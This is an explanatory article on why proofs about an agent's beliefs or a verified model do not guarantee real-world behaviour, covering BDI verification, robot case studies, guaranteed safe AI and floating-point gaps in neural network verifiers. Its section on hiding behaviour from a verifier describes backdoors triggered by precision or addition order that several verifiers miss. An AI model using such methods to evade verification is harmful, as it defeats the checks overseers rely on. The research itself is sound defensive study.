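# Guarantees about an agent's predicted behaviour versus guarantees about its actual behaviour

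## What is the difference between a guarantee about what an agent expects to do and one about what it does?

A guarantee about an autonomous system is a claim, backed by a proof or a body of tests, that the system will stay within certain limits. Some guarantees cover what the system does, such as a guarantee that a delivery robot will not hit anyone. Others cover what the system believes or estimates about its actions, such as a guarantee that the robot will not make a move it rates as likely to hit someone. The two sound alike, so a reader of a technical abstract can easily mistake one for the other. But if the robot's ratings are inaccurate enough, it can satisfy the second guarantee and still hit people repeatedly.

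A belief-level guarantee is a statement about what an agent believes, estimates or expects, including about its own actions and their effects. A behaviour-level guarantee is a statement about what the agent does and what happens in the world as a result. Inferring the second from the first requires an extra assumption, called a transfer condition here. Researchers prove belief-level guarantees in robot verification, Bayesian statistics, the logic of provability and proposals for safe AI, and in each field the hard part is usually finding the transfer condition and checking that it holds.

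### Basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on information about its surroundings. A simple example is a cruise controller that reads the distance to the car ahead and decides whether to accelerate. An agent's beliefs are the information it acts on, and the word doesn't imply consciousness. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) describe this information as "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. In a cruise controller, a belief may be just an entry in memory called "safe" that is set to true or false.

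A world model describes the surroundings and the effects of actions, for instance through equations that give a car's position after one second of braking. A specification states precisely what counts as acceptable, such as "the gap to the car ahead never falls to zero". A guarantee could be a proof that the controller keeps the gap open on every run the equations allow, or an upper bound on the probability of a collision. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what those outputs cause. Without the equations, one could verify that the controller sends the brake command whenever the entry "safe" is false, but not that the car never touches the one ahead.

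A probability estimate is a number that an agent attaches to a possible event: a 0.1% chance, say, that the next move ends in a collision. Calibration is agreement between such numbers and frequencies, so that of all the moves rated at 10%, one in ten does end in a collision. It is a weaker virtue than it sounds. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the limiting case of a predictor that ignores its observations and always returns the overall average, and which is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster in a town where it rains on one day in ten could announce 10% every morning, pass the test, and help nobody decide about an umbrella. (Stronger forms of calibration ask for agreement within narrower groups of cases.)

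### "Always safe" and "always believed safe"

Dennis and colleagues write the distinction as two formulas, in which □ means "at all future moments", ¬ means "not", and **B** means "the agent believes that".

□ ¬bad: at every moment, nothing bad happens.

□ **B** ¬bad: at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad happens.

Dennis and colleagues propose checking the second formula instead of the first, and they acknowledge that the resulting guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". They paraphrase the second formula in English as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker than the formula. An agent with no opinion about a dark corridor satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula, which requires the agent to believe that all is well.

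Neither guarantee implies the other. A robot may believe the way is clear when it is not. It may also believe there is an obstacle when there is none, and so predict danger when it is safe. A conservative estimate may overstate a danger but never understates it, so its errors waste time but do not reduce safety.

The formulas differ in the same way that belief differs from knowledge. In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with both, **K** stands for "the agent knows that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) presents it as uncontroversial that whatever an agent knows is true, written **K**φ → φ, where φ is any statement. This principle does not hold for belief, and Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book is the field's foundational text, considers that the defining difference between knowledge and belief.

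In the standard semantics, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation that its information leaves open. That information never excludes the agent's actual situation, so whatever the agent knows is true. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every situation compatible with its beliefs, but those situations may not include the actual one. Logicians usually require beliefs to be consistent, which doesn't make them true. Asking the agent whether it knows φ doesn't help either. On one principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, an agent that believes something also believes that it knows it, so a mistaken agent would sincerely answer yes.

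If an engineer could prove □ **K** ¬bad, then □ ¬bad would follow at once. From □ **B** ¬bad it follows only with a further premise:

□ (**B** ¬bad → ¬bad): at every moment, if the agent believes that nothing bad happens, then nothing bad happens.

This is the simplest form of a transfer condition. It concerns how the agent's beliefs match its surroundings, so checking that the agent reasons correctly from those beliefs does not establish it.

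### A warehouse robot and a glass wall

Suppose that engineers have verified a warehouse robot's decision program and proved that it never makes a move whose estimated collision risk exceeds 0.1%. The robot then makes 10,000 moves. By its own estimates the expected number of collisions is the sum of the risks of the individual moves, which is at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. (Expected values add up whether or not one move affects the next, so the sum needs no assumption of independence.)

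The warehouse has glass walls that the robot's sensors don't detect. The robot encounters glass on 50 of its 10,000 moves (0.5%) and hits it on half of those, so glass alone causes 25 collisions on average. If the estimates for the other 9,950 moves are sound, those moves may add nearly ten more, for a total of about 35 when the limit is 10.

The proof is correct, and the verified property held throughout. On each of the 50 moves towards glass, the robot saw open floor and estimated a risk of at most 0.1%, so its rule allowed it to go ahead, although the true risk was 50%.

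A stricter rule would not help either. With a limit of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the robot's own estimates would allow at most one expected collision. But if it rates the collision risk of open-looking floor at 0.005%, it will still drive at the glass and have the same 25 collisions. Counting accidents would expose the problem, but only in a building with glass, where at least 0.25% of the moves rated at 0.1% or less end in a collision.

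The numbers are invented, but manufacturers know about the hazard. MiR's *Obstacle detection*, a manual page for an industrial mobile robot, warns that the robot cannot reliably detect walls or obstacles made of glass. *GlassGuard* (2026), which presents a method of mapping glass for robot navigation, explains that laser light may pass through the surface, reflect off it as if from a mirror, or come back too weakly to register. The robot's 3D cameras also detect transparent obstacles poorly, so they tend to miss the same walls as the laser and add less protection than an independent check would.

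According to the manual, users should install physical barriers and not rely on "forbidden zones", areas that the robot is set to keep out of, because an error about its own position or a blocked wheel can carry the robot into one even when it expects to stay out. Physical barriers, such as bollards, work regardless of what the robot expects.

### Three links between what an agent says and what happens

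The glass wall breaks one connection between belief and outcome. In systems that describe themselves in words, two more connections can fail. Together, the three connect what the agent says to what it believes, what it believes to what it chooses, and what it chooses to what happens.

The link between what an agent says and what it believes can fail while the other links hold. Suppose a warehouse robot's status display is stuck on "path clear" while its planner has correctly registered a pallet ahead. The robot stops in time, but anyone who relied on the display was misinformed. In the programs that Dennis and colleagues verify, the beliefs are explicit entries in a data structure, so the checking software can read them directly instead of relying on the agent's reports. A language model has no such list. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Since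 harm depends on countless facts about the world, one might instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. But verifying this calls for a reliable way of extracting beliefs, which is difficult for a system whose workings are opaque.

An agent can have the facts right and still act against them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small maze, described in text, with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases that they present as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway, and its position did not change. These selected cases show that this can happen, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

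The model's reports of its beliefs are also ambiguous, because the researchers obtained them by querying the model separately from the run in which it chose its move. A sceptic could reply that the model acted on a different belief from the one it reported. It is therefore hard to show that the model failed to act on its beliefs without trusting its reports of them. Okcu and colleagues leave the reports out of their main measure, the belief–action gap, which is the expected value lost when an agent does not take the action that its own beliefs and values favour. They estimate the beliefs from the model's internal activations, which requires trusting the decoding method instead of the reports.

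The warehouse robot fails only at the link between what it chooses and what happens. It reports open floor, believes the floor is open, chooses as its rule prescribes, and hits the glass. This link can also break without a false belief about obstacles, as when a robot with a perfect map chooses to stop but slides on a patch of oil. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews the many places where failures can arise, including observation, memory, the prediction of effects, and the execution of the chosen action, and concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone.

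A clean accident record does not show that the links are sound, because failures can cancel out. Strong direct light can make the scanners on MiR's robot register phantom obstacles. Suppose a robot believes such an obstacle is real, reports a clear path because its display is faulty, and drives on because of a bug in its planner. Its report and its choice both conflict with its belief, and the collision it had reason to expect does not happen. An observer would see an uneventful trip even though all three links had failed.

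### Why anyone settles for the weaker guarantee

The main reason to verify an agent's decisions rather than their effects is that the decisions can be checked exhaustively. Dennis and colleagues work with belief–desire–intention agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They use model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program. They observe that an agent's choices are finite, while the real-world effects of those choices are typically infinite. If a warehouse robot's decision program receives six yes-or-no inputs, there are 64 combinations at any step, and a checker can try them all, including implausible ones. The result then holds no matter what the sensors send. Nobody can list everything a warehouse might contain, and Dennis and colleagues regard full verification of an autonomous system together with its environment as impossible.

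People are also often asking a question that a belief-level result can answer. When software takes over from a pilot or an operator, and engineers already trust the underlying machinery, the open question may be whether the software decides as a competent person would with the same information. A check on decisions can rule out the kind of failure where a driver hits a wall in plain view, but not the kind where bad luck or bad eyesight keeps the driver from seeing the wall.

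The third argument concerns hidden assumptions. A proof that nothing bad ever happens is in practice a proof that nothing bad happens in some model of the world. Dennis and colleagues complain that users, and sometimes the modellers themselves, cannot see the assumptions in such models. They would rather prove less about the world and state any assumptions about it separately. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the assumptions in the open, but they favour proofs about outcomes. They argue that every strategy for safe AI relies on some beliefs about the real world, so developers should write those beliefs out as an auditable world model and prove their results relative to it.

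A proof about outcomes fails at the glass wall if its world model leaves out glass, just as the proof about decisions does. But the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues puts the world model in a document that an auditor can check. Before the robot starts work, the auditor could notice that the model includes only walls the sensors can detect. The proof about decisions doesn't include walls, so someone has to remember to ask about them separately.

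## What does verifying an agent's decisions prove?

The programs that Dennis and colleagues verify follow the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model of an agent. Besides its stored beliefs, such a program has desires, which are its long-term goals, and intentions, the goals it is currently pursuing. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, trace the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who intended it as an account of practical reasoning in people.

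Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a programming language for this model. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. Their search-and-rescue robot has a plan triggered by the goal of being able to leave the area. The guard requires, among other things, that the robot believes it is at some square, has no belief that a human is there, and believes that another square is still unchecked. The body then records the current square as empty and sends the robot to the next one.

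Separate software handles the motors and the raw sensor data, and passes the agent facts that are either present or absent. A satellite's agent, for example, receives a fact such as "thruster x is broken", never a fuel pressure of 65.3. This keeps the possible inputs few enough to go through them all.

### How the checker works

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a program model checker, so it explores the runs of the actual program instead of a simplified model. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, and AJPF runs it on a modified Java virtual machine that can save its state, go back and take another branch. Before a check, engineers work out from the code which facts can reach the agent from outside. A small test environment then supplies those facts at random. AJPF follows every possible outcome of each random choice while checking the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action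 against the property under test. If a run violates the property, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives an example small enough to check by hand. A robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if it believes there is a path. The property to verify is that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. Each belief can be present or absent, so there are four cases. If the programmer has given the path plan higher priority, the property holds in three cases but fails when the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because it follows the path. The check includes no real obstacles, so this counterexample shows a command that doesn't fit the robot's belief rather than a collision. According to Dennis, the method typically catches errors of this kind, where several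 things happen at once and the programmer has not said which matters most.

The number of cases grows quickly. The cruise controller described below can receive four facts: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations each time the car acts, including those in which the driver presses both pedals. To check one property, AJPF explored 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes. Dennis reports that assuming the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe cut this to 1,677 states and about eight minutes.

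The restricted check can miss faults. The original program could override a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. When the researchers removed that feature, the program failed the full check but still passed the restricted one, which never included such a driver. In a motorway simulation, a monitor that compared incoming facts with the restricted check's assumptions raised a warning.

Even a check with random inputs makes assumptions. In their satellite work, Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous and let the incoming facts change only when the agent acts.

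### Checking beliefs instead of outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give two reasons for checking □ **B** ¬bad instead of □ ¬bad. Nobody has a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. And people already judge each other this way: someone behaves safely if they take into account the information they have and competently make the safest choice they can see. Fisher and colleagues want to distinguish a robot that causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, which they call "innocent", from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. They also state a rule for intentions, in which **I** means "the agent intends" and ◇ means "at some future moment":

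**B**(φ → ◇ bad) → ¬**I** φ: if the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ.

An engineer can rarely prove the bare formula □ **B** ¬bad. If an agent can perceive danger, a check with random inputs will at some point include a perception of danger, and the formula fails. Fisher and colleagues can't show that a satellite always believes it is on its path, because that would take an "impossibly strong assumption about the environment". They show instead that once the satellite recognises it has left the path, it forms the intention to return. Most useful properties are conditional in this way, linking an action or an intention to a belief.

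Not believing that something bad is happening is weaker than believing that nothing bad is happening, and this difference also affects what engineers can check. AJPF's property language doesn't allow **B** ¬bad, because **B** applies only to a single positive fact. An engineer can write ¬**B** bad, but that is the weaker statement. To express the stronger one, the engineer has to introduce a fact such as "safe", meaning the absence of danger, and write **B** safe.

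The published checks include both kinds of guarantee, so one has to read each property to see which kind it gives. The cruise controller meets the stronger requirement, because it accelerates only if it believes "safe". The leader of a satellite formation meets the weaker one, because it never believes that it has assigned two satellites to the same position. Another weaker requirement, which Fisher and colleagues check for an unmanned aircraft, is that if the aircraft believes it is changing heading near an aerodrome and has no instructions to the contrary, it does not believe that it is turning right.

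### Search and rescue

In the first case study, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a survivor, whom it can detect only from the same square. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove two properties:

- If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty.
- If the robot never believes that it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares it eventually believes that it is there.

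Both are about beliefs alone. To get a conclusion about the rescue, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, it believes it is at a square exactly when it is there, and the human doesn't move. It then follows that the robot eventually finds the human.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot never believes that it sees the human. By the second property, it comes to believe of each square that it has been there, and since its beliefs about its position are correct, it has. So at some point it was in the same square as the human. Because the sensor is correct, the robot must then have believed that it saw the human, which contradicts the supposition. The robot therefore believes at some point that it sees the human, and because the sensor is correct, the human is there.

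The proof depends on the hypothesis about position more than it might seem to. In the published program, the robot adds "at the next square" to its beliefs just before it issues the command to move, so the belief records the command rather than an observation. AJPF would prove the same property even if the robot failed to move.

Now suppose the sensor makes one error and misses the survivor, who is under rubble in the middle square. The robot records that square as empty, and its program never sends it back to a square it believes is empty. It visits the remaining squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Both verified properties hold throughout this run, but the robot fails to find the human because the sensor hypothesis was false once. Fisher and colleagues discuss a similar case and argue that the miss does not make the system incorrect, since it made the best decisions it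 could with its information. That is a fair judgement of the program, but a rescue team would still need to know how often the sensor misses people.

A false alarm can be as harmful as a missed detection. If the robot mistakes a warm pipe for a person, it believes it has found the survivor and is free to leave while the survivor is still under the rubble.

### Satellites

The second case study is a more demanding test, because the researchers had not written the code with verification in mind. They had already run the code in simulation and on physical test vehicles. Each satellite must take a position in a formation in low Earth orbit, and can switch fuel lines if one breaks.

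In the simplest version, nothing breaks and the satellite has to reach the middle of a line. The verified property assumes that whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one, and that whenever it carries out a route, it eventually believes it has arrived. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually believes that it is maintaining the middle position. The check covered 33 states and took ten seconds.

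The conclusion is still about what the agent believes. Dennis and colleagues then state a further hypothesis, that whenever the agent believes it is in the middle, it really is. If that holds, the satellite is guaranteed to reach its position. They don't prove the hypothesis, which would take a separate analysis of the sensors, and they doubt that anyone could guarantee that the agent always succeeds in carrying out a route.

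Allowing for thruster failures weakens the result and increases the computation needed. The verified property is that, if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that a thruster is broken. Verifying this with three thrusters that could fail took 16,609 states and nearly 80 minutes. Verifying a stronger property, that the satellite repairs the fault and still believes it gets into position, was feasible only when a single thruster could fail.

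The verification uncovered faults that simulation and testing had missed. For instance, the program had no proper response if a thruster broke after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had just repaired reported a fault again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for such cases.

### Adaptive cruise control

A proof about outcomes already existed for the third case study. Loos and colleagues had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars obeying a certain rule never collide, given a model of their motion. In this model, a car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits if it is at a safe distance from the one ahead. Otherwise it must brake, unless it is standing still. The safe distance depends on the positions and speeds of both cars, how hard they can brake, and an upper limit on reaction time.

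Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that follows this rule but also has goals of its own, such as driving at the speed limit. With AJPF they proved:

□ (**A** accelerate → **B** safe): whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is at a safe distance.

Here **A** means that the agent has just taken the action. If we also assume that other software calculates "safe" correctly, then the car accelerates only at a safe distance, so its extra goals do not lead it to break that part of the rule.

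However, this property covers only part of the rule of Loos and colleagues. A car that coasts towards the one in front satisfies the property because it never accelerates, but the rule requires it to brake. The agent does have a plan for braking when it stops believing that it is safe. The property that Dennis later checked comes closer to covering this: once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. But "eventually" could be too late, because the collision proof depends on a maximum reaction time and AJPF's property language cannot express time limits.

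### Deriving the transfer condition

The step from belief to fact has the same form in each case study. For safety, the check shows that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, and the transfer condition ensures that this belief is always true. For a goal, the check shows only that the agent believes at some moment that it has reached the goal. If that belief is true whenever the agent holds it, the agent has reached the goal.

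| What the check proves | Transfer condition | What follows | Error that breaks the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ **B** ¬bad | □ (**B** ¬bad → ¬bad) | □ ¬bad | A false all-clear |
| □ ¬**B** bad | □ (bad → **B** bad) | □ ¬bad | A danger the agent fails to notice |
| ◇ **B** good | □ (**B** good → good) | ◇ good | A false belief in success |

The weaker check in the second row needs the stronger condition that the agent notices every danger, rather than having no opinion about some of them. If its beliefs are consistent, an agent that meets this condition also never believes that a dangerous situation is safe, because it already believes the situation is dangerous.

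The same inference works for conditional properties. If the car accelerates only when it believes "safe", and "safe" is true whenever the car believes it, then the car accelerates only when it is safe.

None of this accounts for a sensor that is right most of the time but not always. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove theorems that include error rates. Their example is a theorem that an agent whose sensors and actions are each 98% reliable will, in 97% of cases, never come to believe that it is in a bad state. This theorem would still be about the agent's beliefs, and would need its own transfer condition.

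### Does this verify only good intentions?

One could object that the method verifies only what a machine intends. People in the path of a car care whether it hits them, and a proof that it never knowingly chooses to do so does not guarantee that it won't.

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can honestly promise that a system will always succeed, only that it will always try. They divide a system's correctness into whether it makes the right choices given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Their method verifies only the choices. They point out that the usual safety case for an aircraft simply assumes that the pilot will try to keep it safe, whereas engineers can check whether an autonomous system will try to do so.

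Dividing the question also makes the assumptions visible. One premise of the satellite theorem is that carrying out a route always succeeds, and an engineer who knows how often thrusters fail can see at once that it is too strong.

Verifying an agent's decisions separately also lets engineers use a different tool for each part of a system. Dennis describes a platoon of vehicles in which each follows the one in front. AJPF showed that a vehicle never starts to join the platoon unless it believes that the leader has confirmed its request. UPPAAL, a model checker that handles timing, showed that by the time a vehicle receives the leader's confirmation, a vehicle in the platoon has made room by increasing its distance from the one in front. Dennis concludes that no vehicle starts to join before there is room. But the AJPF result is about believing that the confirmation has arrived, while the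 UPPAAL result is about receiving it. The conclusion therefore also requires the transfer condition to hold for messages, so that a vehicle never believes it has received a confirmation when it hasn't.

A verified result may also be narrower than the overall argument requires. For a search-and-rescue rover, the argument relied on a general statement about how one agent selects its targets, but AJPF had verified that statement only for particular positions on the map.

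The reply to the objection therefore justifies dividing the work in two, but verifying the agent's choices doesn't replace the second half. The objection would still apply to a safety case that verified only those choices.

### Recent use

Much of the later work concerns nuclear sites. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a Gwendolen agent in charge of stopping a small four-wheeled inspection robot whose ordinary navigation software was unverified. The agent's only plan is to send a stop command when it acquires the belief "too close", and then add the belief "stopped". They used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

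The robot was originally required to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. "Immediately" became "eventually" because AJPF has no notion of time. The agent's own plan also adds the belief "stopped", so in the published program this belief means that the agent has sent the stop command, whether or not the wheels have stopped turning.

The property may also be true only because its condition never arises during the check. The published listing of the test environment supplies only one fact at random, "stopped", so unless other code supplies "too close", the agent never acquires that belief.

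Benjumea and colleagues also proved separately, for a model of the component that relays commands to the wheels, that it replaces every speed command with zero after a stop request. They tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory by moving obstacles into its way. In the laboratory, it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. These tests are the evidence that "stopped" matches what the robot actually does. The researchers add that stopping is not always safe, for example next to a hazard.

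The choice of beliefs affects what happens when a sensor fails. This robot acquires the belief "too close" only when it receives a laser reading below 5 cm. If the scanner stops sending data, the robot never acquires that belief and the agent never sends the stop command, yet the verified property still holds. The cruise controller has a safer default, because a car that doesn't believe "safe" is not allowed to accelerate.

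In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a broader design that they had not yet built. A belief–desire–intention agent makes all the high-level decisions, and a second component explains them. In their example, an inspector asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain waypoint, and it answers that the point is too close to a storage drum on its map. The answer correctly reports the agent's reason, but it is right about the drum only if the map is accurate.

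### Why neural networks are different

Luckcuck and colleagues keep neural networks out of the agent's decision-making part and use them only for narrow tasks such as classifying images. AJPF determines whether an agent believes "safe" by checking whether that fact follows from the facts and rules in its program. A neural network has only numerical weights and activations, without facts to look up or plans with readable guards. Beliefs can be decoded from the activations, but they are only as reliable as the decoder.

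The number of possible inputs is also a problem. The cruise controller has 16 combinations of facts to consider at each step, while a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Size is a constraint even for ordinary agents. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), Fisher told Luke Muehlhauser that the aim is to keep the verified agent as small as possible, because proof methods do not scale well.

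Learning complicates verification even when a symbolic agent makes the decisions. Stringer and colleagues outline a Mars rover that would learn new descriptions of its actions when the old ones stopped working, and change its plans to match. They assume that changed plans generally need verifying again, and acknowledge that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms.

For agents built on language models, researchers have tried checking the plan instead of the beliefs. They translate a plan written in ordinary language into a formal model and run a model checker on it. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), none of the studies it covers did this at the scale of realistic long tasks, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. The check also covers only the translated plan, so it doesn't establish that the translation is faithful, that the language model believes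 the plan is safe, or that it will follow the plan.

A verified agent can take its beliefs from a neural network, such as one that labels camera images as "obstacle" or "open floor". The proof about the agent's choices remains valid, but Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cautions that such proofs assume correct sensors, and here the network is part of the sensor. Luckcuck recommends pairing each learned component with a governor, a simpler program that blocks outputs outside set limits. A governor could reject an impossible reading, such as an obstacle at a negative distance. But if the network labels a glass wall "open floor", the governor would probably accept the label, because "open floor" is a normal output.

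## When does a proof about a model hold for the system that runs?

A proof about a robot's decisions can hold even when the robot drives into a glass wall, because the proof doesn't include the wall. Engineers can account for walls by adding a world model and proving something about outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues base their framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI, on this approach. A developer supplies a world model, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that others can check. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to show that the system's outputs meet the specification.

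The guarantee applies only to the world model, even when the verifier proves that the probability of failure is zero. To conclude that nothing bad happens in the warehouse, an engineer also needs the premise that the model allows everything that actually happens there. This premise is the transfer condition, and no proof inside the model can establish it.

A model can satisfy the condition without predicting much. "People in the aisles move at no more than 3 metres per second, in any direction" doesn't predict where a given person will go, but it is true of nearly everyone in a warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and readably. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe under each of them. But a broader model leaves fewer provably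 safe actions. A model that allows for an invisible wall on any stretch of open-looking floor covers the glass, but then the verifier can't approve any forward move.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula that accounts for doubt about the model. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of going wrong, given that it has been right so far. A policy that is provably safe for n steps relative to the model then has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe in reality over those steps. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. In the warehouse, where glass makes the model wrong on 0.5% of moves, the bound is less than 1% after 1,000 moves. But ε comes from somebody's judgement of the model, not from the proof, and engineers who had never thought of glass would have chosen a much smaller value.

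### The dispute over world models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think that adequate models of open environments are out of reach. They point out that proofs are about symbols. For example, engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which ruled out certain faults in the code but did not rule out a crash. The critics add that some proposed applications would require a great deal of modelling, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In 2022, simulating a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes was about the limit of the science, whereas the harm a virus does depends on a whole body over a much longer time. Someone would also have to establish that the physical synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with no faulty part or hidden modification.

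Proponents answer that the model used in a safety proof must be true but need not be detailed. To show that a sequence can't produce an infectious virus, they suggest checking whether any protein it encodes could let a virus into a human cell, and rejecting the sequence if so. That would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body. Critics can reasonably reply that a sequence can do harm by routes other than infection, so someone still has to think of those routes and put them in the model.

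Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poorer model yields a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainty that somebody thought to include. They also argue that if an AI system could plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That does not seem to follow. A dangerous system needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier needs a model that covers every way the plan under review could cause harm. The system's model might also be hidden in a network's weights, where an auditor could make little use of it even if it were accurate.

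The point about assumptions is correct, but it only shows that guaranteed safe AI and its rivals share the same limitation. If nobody can model a setting well enough, then probably no method can guarantee safety there.

Some of the disagreement is about scope. Proponents concede that natural language is too open a domain for a formally safe chatbot, and they prefer applications such as power grids and supply chains. Critics complain that the argument for urgency concerns general-purpose AI while the argument for feasibility concerns closed, well-understood settings. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples from both closed and open settings, including a program that translates code from one language into another and a household robot that must never harm anyone. The translator's world model describes little more than the program's inputs and possible attackers. A convincing world model looks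 within reach for the translator but not yet for the robot.

### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Mismatches between the model and the running system also occur when no outside world is involved. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical neural network, which computes with exact real numbers, from the deployed network, which computes with the limited precision of a particular machine. Verifiers analyse the theoretical network. They typically prove robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image. For a warehouse robot, this might mean that slight changes in brightness cannot change the label from "obstacle" to "open floor".

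A verifier is sound if everything it certifies about its target is true. The verifiers that Szász and colleagues examine come with proofs of soundness, but the target in those proofs is the theoretical network.

Computers store most such numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision 53. Szász and colleagues illustrate the resulting rounding error with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose exact value is 1. From 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upwards, single precision can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which the computer rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision can represent 16,777,217 exactly, so the result is 1.

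The order of operations also affects the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, but 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and on parallel hardware the order can depend on the software library, on how many inputs the machine processes together, and sometimes on chance.

Doing the verification in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would be about the theoretical network, and the deployed network would still round its calculations.

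### What interval methods cover

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic to account for rounding errors in their own calculations. The verifier carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Szász and colleagues confirm that the final interval always contains the exact answer. It also contains the deployed network's answer if the machine adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules.

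If the machine may use any order, the guarantee fails. Szász and colleagues prove that there are then always inputs, and an order for the verifier to follow, for which the interval misses a result that the machine can produce. A small sum in single precision shows how:

- Adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right involves no rounding at all. The verifier gets the interval from 2 to 2, which is exactly right.
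- A machine that computes 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding as it arrives, and returns 0.

So the verifier's bound is correct for the exact sum but excludes the machine's result. If the verifier had added the terms in the machine's order, it would have obtained the interval from 0 to 4, which contains both answers.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order of addition, so as to check only that one, is computationally intractable in general. They show that obvious candidates, such as adding the numbers from largest to smallest, don't always give the lowest result. They also extend the negative result to more refined methods, which track how quantities depend on one another but reduce to interval arithmetic, or something close to it, for a plain sum.

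### Hiding behaviour from a verifier

An attacker can exploit these small discrepancies to change a network's output. Szász and colleagues took a network that classifies handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like those above. The neuron's output depends on the precision or the order of addition, and a backdoor in the rest of the network uses that output to switch to wrong labels in the environment the attacker has chosen. One such network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor with a common software library, labelled 98.11% correctly when given images in batches of ten and 0.11% when given them one at a time.

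They then gave the backdoored networks to eight well-known verifiers. All eight caught the easiest order-based backdoor but missed the hardest one and the precision-based backdoor. The hardest order-based backdoor never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, so the verifiers failed to cover an execution that is possible but that nobody observed. The precision-based backdoor is more worrying, because anyone can trigger it by running the network in the other format.

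Szász and colleagues do not propose a fix. They expect a practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the environment, and a machine that always adds numbers in the same order would help greatly.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) repairs one method of checking robustness. For each rival label, the method computes a margin, which is the score of the network's chosen label minus the rival's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a margin can change per unit of distance between two images. If every margin exceeds L × r, the network gives the same label to every image within distance r of the original.

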